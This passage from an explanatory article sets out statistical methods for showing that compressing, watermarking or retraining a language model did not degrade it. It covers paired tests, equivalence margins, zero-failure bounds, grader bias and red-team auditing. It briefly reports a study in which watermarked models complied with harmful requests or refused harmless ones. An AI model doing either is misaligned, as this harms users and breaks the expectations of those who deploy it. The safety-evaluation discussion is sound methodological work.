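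DVE's developers adapted an older removal method, SLD, to FLUX and searched over its settings. One version had a CLIP score of 31.83, higher than the unedited model's 30.85, and an FID of 117.44 with 480 captions, about 2 points worse than the unedited model's. When they looked at the pictures, they found that quality had "seriously declined", with blur and artifacts. A developer who relied on the two scores would have had little warning of this. The team reported no such decline for EraseAnything's removal of Van Gogh, which had a slightly worse FID of 117.97. Their inspection was informal, and with 480 captions a gap of 2 points could be noise, so Inception's features may not be the reason FID failed to reflect the decline.

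A claim that an edit preserved image quality also requires a harder test of the metric than agreement with people across different generators. A metric might always rank a poor generator below a good one and still miss a light edit that makes faces slightly waxy. To test for that, researchers would show people images from the original and edited models, made from the same prompts and in random order, and check whether their preferences follow the change in the score.

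## Language models: equal accuracy with different answers

Developers of language models usually base a preservation claim on benchmark accuracy. Accuracy is a plain average, so it has none of FID's bias, and premise 2 holds as long as both models are scored the same way. But if two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly, the number they both get right can be anywhere from 20 to 60.

Evaluators can tell these cases apart because they normally put the same questions to both models. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, compared Llama-3.1 8B Instruct, an open language model from Meta, with compressed versions of itself on 25,282 questions from six benchmarks. One version kept its working memory of the text in 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones. Its results and the original's form a two-by-two table:

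| | Original right | Original wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Compressed right** | 9,487 | 1,042 |
| **Compressed wrong** | 1,241 | 13,512 |

The compressed model got 1,241 questions wrong that the original got right, and 1,042 right that the original got wrong. That is a net loss of 199 correct answers, which lowered accuracy by 0.79 percentage points from 42.43%. The discordance rate, the share of the 25,282 questions on which exactly one model is right, is 9.0%. It is more than eleven times the drop in accuracy because most of the losses and gains cancel.

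### Why the error depends on disagreement

Give each question a value of 1 if only the original is right, −1 if only the compressed model is right, and 0 if both are right or both are wrong. The average of these values is the drop in accuracy, δ. Their squares are 1 for discordant questions and 0 for all others, so the average square is the discordance rate, p. The variance of a single value is therefore p − δ², and the standard error of the drop over n questions is

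√((p − δ²)/n)

This gives a standard error of 0.19 points for the table above. Treating the two accuracies as independent inflates it to 0.44 points, because this ignores that an unusually hard set of questions lowers both scores. The drop is 4.2 times the correct standard error but only 1.8 times the inflated one.

When the drop is small, δ² is negligible and the standard error depends almost entirely on how often the models disagree. The standard error is twice as large for two models that disagree on 16% of the questions as for two that disagree on 4%, even if all four models are equally accurate.

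### A test that detects losses

Kübler and colleagues adapted a test that the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947. The test ignores the questions on which the models agree. If the models are equally accurate, each discordant question is as likely to be a loss as a gain. In the table above, 1,241 of the 2,283 discordant questions were losses. Equally accurate models would produce at least that many losses about 1.7 times in 100,000, so the drop is very unlikely to be due to chance. The test computes this probability exactly and is one-sided, so only an excess of losses counts as evidence.

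The team also tested changes that should do no harm in theory, such as running the same model again or on different hardware. These are five of their comparisons, including two for the larger Llama-3.3 70B on 20,282 questions. (The intervals come from applying the formula above to their published counts.)

| Changed model | Change in accuracy (points) | 90% interval | Discordance | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
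| 8B, same model run again | +0.02 | −0.10 to +0.14 | 1.3% | 0.63 |
| 8B, 8-bit weights and calculations | +0.04 | −0.26 to +0.35 | 8.7% | 0.60 |
| 8B, 8-bit working memory | −0.79 | −1.10 to −0.48 | 9.0% | 0.00002 |
| 70B, 8-bit working memory | −0.29 | −0.52 to −0.05 | 4.2% | 0.025 |
| 70B, 8-bit weights and calculations | −0.20 | −0.40 to +0.01 | 3.2% | 0.063 |

The test flagged none of the four changes that should be harmless, and it flagged the 0.29-point loss in the 70B model. But the 70B result is too weak to support Kübler and colleagues' claim that their tests can "confidently" attribute drops of 0.3% to real degradation. They ran three versions of the test on each model and flagged the model if any p-value fell below 0.05, a rule that could produce false alarms up to 15% of the time. To keep the rate at 5%, the smallest of the three p-values would have to be below about 0.017, and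 here it was 0.025.

One of the three versions looks for a loss concentrated in a single benchmark. It flagged a compressed 8B model that had lost only 0.11 points overall. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, that model got 17 questions wrong that the original had answered correctly, and got 4 right that the original had missed. A pooled average can hide such a loss, just as an average over everyday captions can hide damage to one painter's style.

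McNemar's test can't prove that a model is undamaged. The two 70B models have similar intervals, but the test detected a loss in only one of them. The other may still have lost 0.4 points. With 1,000 questions instead of 25,282, the test would miss a real loss of 0.79 points at 9% discordance about four times in five.

The flagged 70B model, by contrast, would pass an equivalence test with a margin of 1 point.

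### Does disagreement matter if accuracy is unchanged?

In 2024 Dutta and colleagues proposed judging compressed models by discordance, which they called flips, because models with almost unchanged accuracy often gave different answers from the originals. Kübler and colleagues object that harmless changes also cause flips. When they ran the same 8B model twice with the same command, the answers to 328 of 5,000 mathematics questions changed between right and wrong. They had set the model to choose the most probable next word every time, which in theory should produce identical answers. But the hardware rounds its calculations, and small rounding differences can change which word the model chooses when two are almost equally probable.

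Second, they argue that discordance doesn't distinguish losses from gains. The 8B model with 8-bit weights and the one with an 8-bit working memory had almost the same discordance (8.7% and 9.0%), but only the latter lost accuracy.

Both points count against using discordance to measure damage. But a preservation claim is a claim that behaviour stayed the same, and disagreements are direct evidence about that. The right comparison is with how often the original model disagrees with itself when rerun. For the 8B model with 8-bit weights, discordance was 8.7%, compared with 1.3% for a rerun of the original. Accuracy changed by at most about a third of a point, but the compression clearly changed which questions the model gets right. A company that uses the model for a task it has already checked, such as sorting insurance claims, might care about this even if the overall error rate is the same.

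Discordance also understates how much the answers change, because it leaves out questions on which both models are wrong in different ways.

### How many questions an equivalence test needs

*Certifying Compressed Language Models*, by Amogh Singh, uses discordance to plan equivalence tests. For a margin m, Singh's formula for the number of questions is

n = p(1.645 + 0.842)²/m²

The sample size formula is meant to give TOST an 80% chance of passing when the true difference is zero. As explained earlier, that requires 1.282 instead of 0.842. The paper's appendix justifies 1.645 but gives no reason for 0.842. With Singh's numbers, TOST would pass two equally accurate models only about 60% of the time. Reaching 80% takes 39% more questions.

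The table shows the effect for a margin of 2 points, at the median discordance that Singh found for each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Median discordance | Questions by Singh's formula | Questions for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (reasoning about stories) | 3.4% | 519 | 720 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 4.8% | 749 | 1,040 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 7.7% | 1,184 | 1,640 |
| MMLU (57 school and professional subjects) | 14.0% | 2,164 | 3,000 |

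GSM8K's standard test set has 1,319 questions, which is enough by Singh's formula but not after the correction. With that many questions, TOST would have only about a 67% chance of finding two equally accurate models equivalent.

The general approach is still sound and needs fewer questions. An evaluator who treated the two models' MMLU results as independent samples would need 3.6 times as many. A harder benchmark doesn't necessarily need more questions. Models score lower on GPQA than on MMLU, but compression changes fewer of their results on GPQA, so it needs about a third as many questions.

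### What developers of compressed models report

Singh took these discordance rates from published question-by-question results for 1,707 pairings of a compressed model with a benchmark or part of one. The median discordance was 12.0% and the median net change in accuracy was 2.2 points, a ratio of about 5.4. In 128 of the 145 pairings where the compressed model had exactly the same accuracy as the original, the two models still disagreed on some questions. In the most extreme case, a geography test with 198 questions, the compressed model got 34 questions wrong that the original had answered correctly, and got 34 right that the original had missed.

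About 71% of the pairings showed neither a significant difference nor equivalence within 2 points. Most of the pairings come from volunteers who compressed models in 2023, and the rest from a single company, so the results describe the available evidence rather than compression in general. Many also cover a single school subject with few questions, which makes an inconclusive result more likely.

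Singh then audited 17 published claims that a compressed model performs as well as its original, but excluded one because the quoted sentence did not appear in its source. None of the remaining 16 sources declared a margin in advance. Ten made the claim only in words such as "negligible", and six gave a measured result. None released question-by-question results for the benchmarks behind its claim, so outsiders could not run McNemar's test or TOST.

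Five of the 16 claims couldn't be assessed numerically, for reasons such as a missing sample size. Of the other 11, ten were based on enough questions, by Singh's formula, for a 2-point margin across the middle half of the discordance rates observed in similar models. The eleventh, from the paper that introduced a compression method called GPTQ, was based on 1,838 questions. The formula requires between 1,364 and 4,328, so 1,838 was enough at some of those discordance rates but not at others.

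Using 1.282 in the formula raises the lower figure to about 1,890, which makes the GPTQ evaluation too small across the whole range, though only just at the lower end. The other ten evaluations still have enough questions, and their authors could probably have supported a 2-point margin if they had declared one and published the paired results. The audit therefore shows inadequate reporting more than a shortage of data, and Singh does not call any of the claims false.

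### Two compression methods and five calibration draws

GPTQ and another method, AWQ, each use a small sample of text to decide how to compress a model's weights to 4 bits. Singh applied both methods to four models, using five different draws of 128 text samples and giving both methods the same text in each draw.

Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, had an average accuracy on 1,000 GSM8K questions of 74.28% with GPTQ and 73.70% with AWQ, a gap of 0.58 points. The GPTQ version alone was right on 9.12% of the questions and the AWQ version alone on 8.54%, so exactly one version was right on 17.66% (the discordance). Singh gives 2,730 as the number of questions needed to show equivalence within 2 points, but the corrected figure is about 3,780.

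Whether GPTQ or AWQ looked better depended on the draw. GPTQ's lead was 2.2, 1.6, −2.3, 0.2 and 1.2 points in the five draws. The ranking reversed like this in five of the eight combinations of model and benchmark.

Three of those reversals were on GSM8K, where 1,000 questions are too few to rule out chance. The two on MMLU are much better evidence because they are based on 14,042 questions. For Llama-3.1 8B, GPTQ trailed AWQ by 4.7 points in one draw and led by 1.8 in another, and the standard error of each difference was only about 0.4 points.

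The draw plays the same role here as the training seed did for image generators, so a claim about GPTQ or AWQ in general needs results from several draws.

### When the scoring changes the result

Singh also found that the accuracy of one unchanged model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, rose from 0.232 to 0.566 when a different rule extracted its answers. The model often wrote a dollar sign before the final number, and the stricter rule rejected every such answer. That rule discarded 617 of 1,000 responses, 336 of which were correct under another rule.

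A strict scoring rule that rejects answers with a dollar sign can distort a before-and-after comparison even when the same code scores both models. If compression made the model drop the dollar sign, its accuracy would jump although its arithmetic was no better. A rule that rejects nearly everything can instead hide differences, because two models that both score zero have no discordant questions and look equivalent. Kübler and colleagues came close to this when a scoring mismatch gave the original 70B model almost no points in mathematics, and they left that benchmark out.

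Software faults can also look like damage to the model. A 4-bit version of the 70B model scored 17.70%, down from 57.15%, but the drop was much smaller when the team ran a spot check with different software. They suspect a bug in the program that served the model.

### A watermark tested on 20 million responses

Watermarking is a safety measure that makes a model's text identifiable. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind built for its Gemini chatbot. A language model writes by repeatedly drawing the next token, a word or part of one, from a list of probabilities. SynthID-Text draws many candidates from that list and runs a knockout tournament between them. In each round, it uses a secret key and the previous four tokens to give each candidate a score of 0 or 1, and the higher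 score wins. Anyone with the key can check whether a text contains unusually many high-scoring tokens.

The scores are effectively random, so the two candidates in a match are equally likely to win. The winner therefore follows the model's original probabilities when averaged over the possible scores. The team proves that a version of the scheme also preserves, on average, the probability of each whole response.

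Dathathri and colleagues then tested the watermark on live traffic, sending some queries to a watermarked Gemini and an equal number to an unwatermarked one. Across about 20 million responses, the rate of thumbs-up ratings was 0.01% higher with the watermark and that of thumbs-down ratings was 0.02% lower. Neither difference was significant, and they concluded that the difference in quality was "negligible".

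The article's main text declares no margin and prints no interval. The important sample size is also missing, because the rates are shares of the ratings received, and most users of a chatbot don't rate its responses. Suppose users rated 1% of the responses, which would be 100,000 ratings for each version. The standard error of the difference would then be at most 0.22 percentage points, and the data would support a margin of about 0.4 points. If users rated only one response in a thousand, the smallest margin would be about 1.2 points. Either might be good enough for a chatbot, but readers can't tell which one applies. (The rounded figures are also hard to interpret. The two rates add up to 100%, so in percentage points the changes should be equal and opposite. They make sense as relative changes if roughly two thirds of the ratings were positive.)

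In a smaller study, people compared watermarked and ordinary answers to 3,000 questions and showed no significant preference on any of five aspects of quality. Even with no ties, the 90% interval for the share preferring the watermarked answer would have been about ±1.5 percentage points.

Ratings measure user satisfaction and give little evidence about safety, since a user who asks for something dangerous and gets it may well give a thumbs-up. The mathematical guarantee is also limited, because it applies to an average over the random scores, while a deployed system keeps using the same key. Suppose a borderline request leaves the model equally likely to comply or refuse, depending on one word. After 30 rounds of the tournament, one key could make it refuse almost every time and another almost never. These effects should balance out over many different requests, but not for someone who keeps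 repeating the same one. Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that the version they tested makes responses less varied.

Google has since used the watermark in Gemini. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) announces that future Claude models will use a version of SynthID-Text to comply with the EU's AI Act. It states that the watermark has no practical impact on quality, citing the Gemini experiment, which found no significant difference, and internal tests for which it gives no numbers. A 2024 null result for Gemini, already missing its margin, is therefore part of the evidence for another company's models.

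*Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) provides a better test of whether the SynthID-Text watermark changes a model's prose. The study fixed its equivalence bounds in advance, then had two open models answer 500 questions with and without the watermark. It measured perplexity, which is lower when another language model finds the text easier to predict. The watermark lowered perplexity by 0.3% on each model, with intervals well inside the 5% margin. As a control, the study regenerated the unwatermarked answers with a new sampling seed, which changed perplexity by 1.5% on one model. These results support the claim that the watermark doesn't affect ordinary prose. They can't show whether it changes refusals, because the study discarded any question that a model refused to answer.

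*Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models* (2025) tested seven models and found that watermarking could change their truthfulness, safety and helpfulness in ways that measures of text quality didn't detect. Some watermarked models complied with harmful requests, and others refused harmless ones. The study's proposed remedy modifies a different watermark, Gumbel, so its findings don't necessarily apply to SynthID-Text, but they show why a claim about safety needs its own equivalence test on refusals.

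In an informal quiz described in *Readers can't identify watermarked AI text*, Goedecke tested whether readers notice SynthID-Text by asking them to pick the watermarked answer out of three, ten times. About 4,700 people scored 3.44 on average, compared with 3.33 for guessing. This excess would be about five standard errors if every guess were independent, but it is only one extra correct answer per 90 or so questions. Goedecke suspects that it comes from people who chose the first option every time, which would have scored 4.

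### Detecting a changed model behind an interface

Many people use language models through an online service and can't see whether the provider has compressed or replaced the model. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) uses MMD to compare the service's answers with those of the original model. The kernel counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token. If the service has changed the model, an answer from the service and one from the original will tend to match in fewer positions than two answers from the same source.

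This approach doesn't require answers to be right or wrong, so it works for open-ended writing. In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of ten answers per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% against compressed and watermarked models. Its power was much lower against a model that differed only in running at 16-bit instead of 32-bit precision. In the summer of 2024, the test flagged 11 of 31 services offering Llama models, and each audit cost less than a dollar. One service's answers differed from the original model's about as much as those of GPT-3.5-Turbo, a different model made by OpenAI.

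In one simulation, Gao, Liang and Guestrin trained Llama-3 8B further on computer code and then had it continue Wikipedia articles. After only one pass through 1,000 training examples, their test detected the change in the model more than half the time. An edit aimed at one kind of output can therefore alter others that seem unrelated, and a benchmark that scores answers as right or wrong might not detect this.

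A detected change in a model's outputs does not by itself show that the model has got worse. On a set of programming problems, differences in accuracy between services explained only about 39% of the variation in the distance between their outputs. Some pairs of services were far apart even though both solved almost none of the problems, because their incorrect programs contained different errors.

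Passing the test also does not show that the other 20 services were unchanged. To check that, a user could combine the same kernel with Liu and Gandy's equivalence test and set the margin using known changes, such as the switch from 32-bit to 16-bit precision. But the kernel compares tokens one position at a time, so two models that combine words differently could still have a distance of zero.

*AgentProv* (2026) applies the idea to AI agents, which use a language model to choose between tools such as a search engine or a calculator. It gives the agent a fixed set of situations and records which tool it picks in each. Its kernel is 1 if two choices match in the same situation and 0 otherwise, so the squared MMD is the sum of the squared differences between the two agents' tool frequencies. In a single situation, if the original picks search 70% of the time and the calculator 30%, and the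 changed model picks them 60% and 40%, the squared MMD is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. The distance is zero only if the two agents choose tools with the same frequencies in every situation tested, but they could still differ in what they do with the tools.

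## How safety evaluations should report uncertainty

Suppose a developer retrains a chatbot to refuse requests for help with cyberattacks. The release report will probably make a usefulness claim, that the chatbot still answers harmless requests as readily as before, and a harm claim, that it has not become more willing to help with other dangerous requests, such as those about weapons. The harm claim needs evidence too, because retraining can weaken old refusals while adding new ones.

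A false claim that a safeguard has not reduced usefulness leads to needless refusals, but users complain and the developer can fix the problem. Demanding very strong evidence would also delay the safeguard, so an error rate of 5% and a margin based on what users will tolerate are reasonable. If a claim that harmful responses have not increased is false, people may get dangerous help for months, and they have no reason to complain. That justifies a much smaller margin and a lower error rate, such as the 2.5% that European drug regulators use.

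A non-inferiority test is enough for the harm claim, since a fall in harmful answers is welcome. An equivalence test is better for the usefulness claim, because a large fall in refusals might mean that the model now refuses fewer requests of every kind.

The lack of a significant rise in harmful answers would be weak evidence that the model had not become more harmful. With 300 dangerous prompts per model, a significance test would miss a doubling of harmful answers from 1% to 2% about three times in four.

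### Related questions and repeated answers

Safety test sets often contain many versions of the same request. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains how to calculate a standard error when questions come in related groups, or clusters. If sᵢ is the score on question i and s̄ the average over n questions, then

clustered variance = ordinary variance + (1/n²) × [sum of (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄) over all pairs i ≠ j in the same cluster]

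The sum counts each pair in both orders. If a model tends to get all the questions in a cluster right or all of them wrong, most of these products are positive and the variance grows. The clustered standard error is the square root of this variance.

On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the ordinary standard error for an Anthropic model was 0.44 points and the clustered standard error was 1.34 points. The questions therefore gave about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. On RACE-H, another reading test, clustering raised the standard error by only 10%.

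When prompts come in clusters of equal size m and scores within a cluster have correlation r, the variance of the mean score is about 1 + (m − 1)r times what it would be if the prompts were independent. If a red team writes 100 dangerous requests and rewords each one 20 times, a correlation of 0.3 makes this factor 6.7, so the 2,000 prompts give about the same precision as 300 independent ones.

In a before-and-after comparison, the evaluator applies the same formula to the difference between the two models' scores on each question. *Beyond Point Estimates* (Hong, Lim and Bae, 2026) uses this kind of variance in a non-inferiority test with a margin declared beforehand. The test also covers measures that are not plain averages, such as sensitivity, the share of harmful cases that a filter catches. However, it relies on a normal approximation and excludes rates of exactly 0% or 100%.

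Several answers to the same prompt also form a cluster. If the evaluator averages K answers to each of n prompts, the variance of the overall score is

(V + W/K)/n

where V is the variance between prompts in the model's chance of success, and W is the average variance between answers to a single prompt. More answers reduce only W/K. In Miller's example, where those chances are spread evenly from 0 to 1, taking four answers instead of one halves the variance, but no number of answers can reduce it by more than two thirds.

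An evaluator can measure V and W in a pilot to decide whether to write more prompts or collect more answers. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates these two kinds of variance. NIST's summary describes two reasoning tasks on which a set of models averaged roughly 83%. On word problems about tables, the models answered each question fairly consistently but did much better on some questions than on others, so more questions would help most. On questions about logical fallacies, answers to the same question varied more, so repeated answers would be more useful.

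Setting the model's temperature to zero, so that it always picks the most probable next word, may remove W with less computation, but Miller warns that it can change the average being measured. Suppose that in a safety test, a model starts its answer to a dangerous request with "Sure" 10% of the time and "Sorry" 90% of the time. At temperature zero it will always start with "Sorry", and the evaluator will record no harmful answers. If an edit to the model raised the 10% to 40%, the score would still not change. Evaluators should test at the temperature that users get.

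Miller's sample-size formula is designed for detecting differences between models. If the paired differences have a variance of 1/9, an evaluator needs 969 independent questions for an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point gap. If the models are truly equal, the evaluator needs about 1,060 questions for an 80% chance of showing that they are within 3 points of each other.

### The questions in the test and the questions outside it

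The width of an error bar depends on which population the claim is about. Keller and colleagues distinguish benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all similar questions. The choice of 300 test problems adds no uncertainty to an estimate of how often a model would solve those problems, but it does add uncertainty to an estimate for all similar problems, so the second interval is wider. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A claim of no degradation is nearly always about requests outside the test, so it needs the wider interval.

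They also fit generalized linear mixed models, a kind of hierarchical model. In a simple version, the log-odds of a correct answer are the sum of a term for the language model and a term for the question's difficulty. The difficulties are assumed to follow a bell curve, whose width the analysis estimates. Keller and colleagues applied such models to 22 language models on three benchmarks. Their estimates of generalized accuracy were similar to those from plain averages but had narrower intervals. The extra precision comes from extra assumptions, some of which the evaluator can check.

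A hierarchical model can also estimate how much an edit changed each category of request, pulling noisy results for small categories towards the overall average. This usually makes the estimates more accurate, but it can hide the damage a safety evaluator is looking for. Suppose harmful answers rose by 10 points in a category with a standard error of 7 points, while the average category did not change. If the model assumes the true changes have a standard deviation of 2 points between categories, it will shrink the rise to 10 × 4/(4 + 49), or about 0.8 points. The smaller estimate is sensible if the edit affected all categories similarly, but the raw figure is closer to the truth if the edit broke this category in particular. A report should give both figures, and the evaluator should collect more data on that category.

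### Small tests and zero failures

The usual 95% interval treats the average as normally distributed. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested this approximation on simulated evaluations with known true scores. With 100 questions and true accuracies spread evenly between 0% and 100%, the 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals also did poorly.

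The approximation is much worse for rare events. If a model gives a harmful answer 1% of the time, there is a 37% chance that 100 independent prompts will produce none. The measured rate and its estimated standard error are then both 0, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%. The nominal 95% interval contains the true rate only 63% of the time.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval, which keeps a sensible width when the observed rate is 0%, or a Bayesian interval. If the Bayesian prior treats all rates as equally likely and s of n answers are harmful, the true rate has a Beta(1 + s, 1 + n − s) posterior distribution, and the interval's endpoints are percentiles of that distribution.

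If a model's true failure rate is r, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible after n trials without a failure, which is roughly 3/n. With 300 trials, the limit is 0.99%, so a model that never failed in testing could still fail about once in every 100 trials. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure.

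Perfect scores before and after an edit are even weaker evidence about how the edit changed the failure rate. An edit might raise the rate of harmful answers a hundredfold, from 0.005% to 0.5%, and the edited model would still have a 22% chance of passing 300 trials without a failure. The results do show that any rise is below about 1 percentage point, but they don't limit how many times higher the new rate might be.

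The limit of 0.99% also assumes independent trials. If the 300 trials are ten rewordings of each of 30 requests, and the model either always or never fails on a given request, the evaluator effectively has 30 trials and the limit is 9.5%. A clustered standard error does not reveal the problem, because it is also zero when there are no failures. The evaluator has to estimate the correlation from earlier data or assume the worst case. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations with related questions, only a Bayesian model that included the clusters gave reliable intervals at every sample size.

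Miller recommends normal confidence intervals for tests with many questions, and Bowyer and colleagues accept them for tests with thousands. But safety tests often have many questions overall and few in some categories. Evaluators should therefore choose a method that suits the number of questions in the smallest category they make a claim about.

### Many benchmarks

A developer who tests for losses on 20 independent benchmarks at the 5% level has a 64% chance of finding at least one significant loss by luck, even if nothing changed. The standard remedy is to require stronger evidence for each loss. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026), which includes safety benchmarks, applies the Benjamini–Hochberg correction to its main tests and labels the others exploratory. This correction limits the expected share of false alarms among the results it flags.

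Corrections for multiple comparisons are appropriate when looking for differences, but they make real losses harder to flag. A developer who corrects for 20 benchmarks is therefore more likely to report "no significant regressions" when the model has in fact become worse.

A claim of equivalence on all 20 benchmarks needs no correction for multiple comparisons, because every test has to pass, as with the two halves of TOST. But this requirement reduces power. If each test has an 80% chance of passing an unchanged model and the tests are independent, all 20 will pass only 1.2% of the time. To raise this to 80%, each test needs a 98.9% chance of passing, which takes about twice as many prompts per benchmark.

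Some developers will prefer to list only the benchmarks that passed. This requires a correction for multiple comparisons, because the more benchmarks they try, the more will pass by chance. Readers also need to see the benchmarks that failed.

### Looking at the results as they arrive

Evaluators often check results during a test and stop when the answer seems clear. Suppose an edited model is worse by exactly the allowed margin, and an evaluator runs a non-inferiority test at the 5% level after each of five equal batches, stopping at the first pass. The chance of a false pass is about 13%. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, point out that someone who keeps checking an ordinary p-value is certain to reject a true hypothesis eventually.

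They use e-processes instead, which are running versions of the e-values introduced earlier. An e-process works like the money of a gambler who starts with 1 and bets against the hypothesis at each observation. If the hypothesis is true, the game is fair or unfavorable to the gambler, so the money has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, whenever the evaluator looks.

For example, to show that a model gives harmful answers less than 1% of the time, an evaluator could bet that the true rate is 0.2%. Each harmless answer multiplies the evaluator's money by 0.998/0.99, or about 1.008, and each harmful one multiplies it by 0.2. If no answers are harmful, it takes about 370 to multiply the money by 20, compared with 299 in a test of fixed size. Each harmful answer means about 200 more harmless ones are needed. The advantage is that the evaluator may stop or continue at any point.

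The same method can monitor a deployed model for a rise in its rate of harmful answers. A bet that the rate is 3%, against the hypothesis that it is at most 1%, triples the money after each harmful answer and cuts it by 2% after each harmless one. If the rate has risen to 3%, the alarm sounds after about 230 answers on average, so the lack of an alarm in the first 50 answers is no evidence that the rate has not risen.

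Red-teamers choose each prompt after seeing the last result, so their failure rate does not estimate an average. Zhou and colleagues instead test two hypotheses: that the model performs acceptably on every group of inputs above a certain size, and that the auditor's strategy will eventually find a group on which it doesn't. In their experiments, the method sometimes reached a conclusion after only 20 observations. But passing the audit shows that the model is robust only if the auditor's strategy would have found a weak group had one existed. How informative it is to report that a red team found no new failures therefore depends on how good the team is at finding them. One way to check this is to plant a known weakness in a copy of the model and see whether the team finds it.

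### Errors by automated graders

Safety evaluations usually rely on another language model to judge whether each answer is harmful. Suppose this grader catches 80% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. If these rates stay the same before and after an edit, the measured change in the rate of harmful answers will be 0.80 − 0.05 = 0.75 times the true change. A true rise of 1 point would appear as 0.75 points, and if the confidence interval is narrow enough, all of it could fall below a 1-point margin.

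An edit can also change the grader's error rates. For example, harmful answers might rise from 2% to 3% while the edited model writes more cautiously, so the grader wrongly flags 4% of its harmless answers instead of 5%. If the grader catches 80% of harmful answers from both models, the measured rate falls from 0.02 × 0.80 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 6.5% to 0.03 × 0.80 + 0.97 × 0.04 = 6.3%, even though the true rate has risen by half. Using the same grader for both models does not prevent this failure of premise 2, which also affects FID.

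Evaluators can correct an automated grader's bias by having people grade a random sample of each model's answers. They then take the grader's average over all answers and add the average difference in the sample, human grade minus automated grade. This method, called prediction-powered inference, removes the grader's bias if the human grades are right, but the size of the human sample limits its precision. If people and the grader disagree on 5% of answers, a sample of 500 answers per model adds a standard error of about 1 point to each model's score, even if the grader has marked a million answers.

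Deciding whether a grader is good enough to replace a person is also a non-inferiority question. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) replaces one human label per item with a language model's and measures how well the labels then agree. By default, the model passes if the evidence shows that disagreement grows by less than 10%. Language models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset with a standard prompt, and in 95 with the best of several prompts for each model. About 100 items were often enough to show that a model passed.

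A pass is limited evidence that a grader is reliable enough for safety work. The allowance grows when people disagree more, as they may about borderline harm. A pass also covers only the items tested, so a grader could pass on the original model's answers and still misjudge the edited model's. The human-graded sample therefore has to include answers from both models.

### What official guidance asks for

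The fullest official guidance is *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, published in July 2026 by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union. It recommends that evaluators report standard errors or intervals, run several trials per item, use power analysis to choose the number of items, check automated graders against human judgments, and keep full logs. It also describes preregistration (documenting and approving the experiments before getting access to the model) as best practice.

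The document mainly covers tests of what a model can do. It does not cover refusal tests, red-teaming, tests of how a model tends to behave, or the interpretation of results. Its advice does not include setting an equivalence margin. An evaluator could follow all of it, find a non-significant rise in harmful answers with a wide interval, and still write "no regression".

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators who tune their prompts to do so on separate items, and suggests keeping 20–30% of the items for the final score as a starting point. This can make a small sample smaller. A 500-item test would leave 100 to 150 items, few enough for confidence intervals based on the normal approximation to be unreliable. The network notes that the absolute number of items kept matters more than the percentage.

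In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST invited comments in January 2026 on draft voluntary guidelines, which include a section on analysing and reporting results. The NIST report by Keller and colleagues followed in February and supplies the statistical models.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, according to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. For a preservation claim, internal validity corresponds to premises 2 to 4. External validity, meaning that test results carry over to real conditions, is part of premise 5.

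### A reporting template

Miller suggests publishing the number of questions and clusters, and the paired difference between models with its standard error and confidence interval. A claim of no degradation also needs to state the population, the margin and the verdict. The table uses invented numbers to fill in a template for the retrained chatbot from the start of this section.

| Item | Usefulness claim | Harm claim |
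|---|---|---|
| Claim | The refusal rate on harmless requests changed by less than 1 point | The share of dangerous scenarios that ever produce dangerous help rose by less than 0.2 points |
| Population | Harmless requests that users sent in October | Dangerous requests outside cybersecurity, as written by 12 experts |
| Reference | The chatbot before retraining, at the same settings | The same |
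| Sample size | 10,000 requests from different users, one answer per model | 300 unrelated scenarios, ten answers per model |
| Raw result | 225 requests newly refused, 175 newly answered (+0.50 points) | No dangerous help from either model |
| Estimator and bias correction | Paired difference, minus 0.10 points after people graded answers to 2,000 further requests | Exact limit for zero failures; experts read every answer that an oversensitive grader flagged |
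| Sources of variance included | Requests, answers and the human correction, but not retraining | Scenarios and answers, but not retraining |
| Interval | 90%: −0.02 to +0.82 points | One-sided 97.5% limit: +1.2 points |
| Margin and reason | 1 point; above that, the product team would redesign the safeguard | 0.2 points; users can retry, so one dangerous answer in ten is a failure |
| Verdict | Equivalent | Undecided |
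| Item-level data | Both models' results for each request, by topic | Both models' results by scenario number; an outside evaluator holds the text |

The usefulness interval combines two standard errors. The first is 0.20 points and comes from the 400 requests on which the models differed. The second is 0.16 points and comes from the 2,000 further requests, on 10 of which people and the grader disagreed about the difference between the models. Combined in quadrature, they give a standard error of 0.25 points. The interval extends 1.645 times that, or 0.42 points, on either side of the corrected estimate of 0.40.

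The harm claim is undecided because 300 scenarios are too few for a margin of 0.2 percentage points, even with no failures before or after retraining. A conventional report might have called this result "no regression." About 1,840 scenarios without a failure would support the claim at the 2.5% level, or about 2,800 if the retrained model failed on one.

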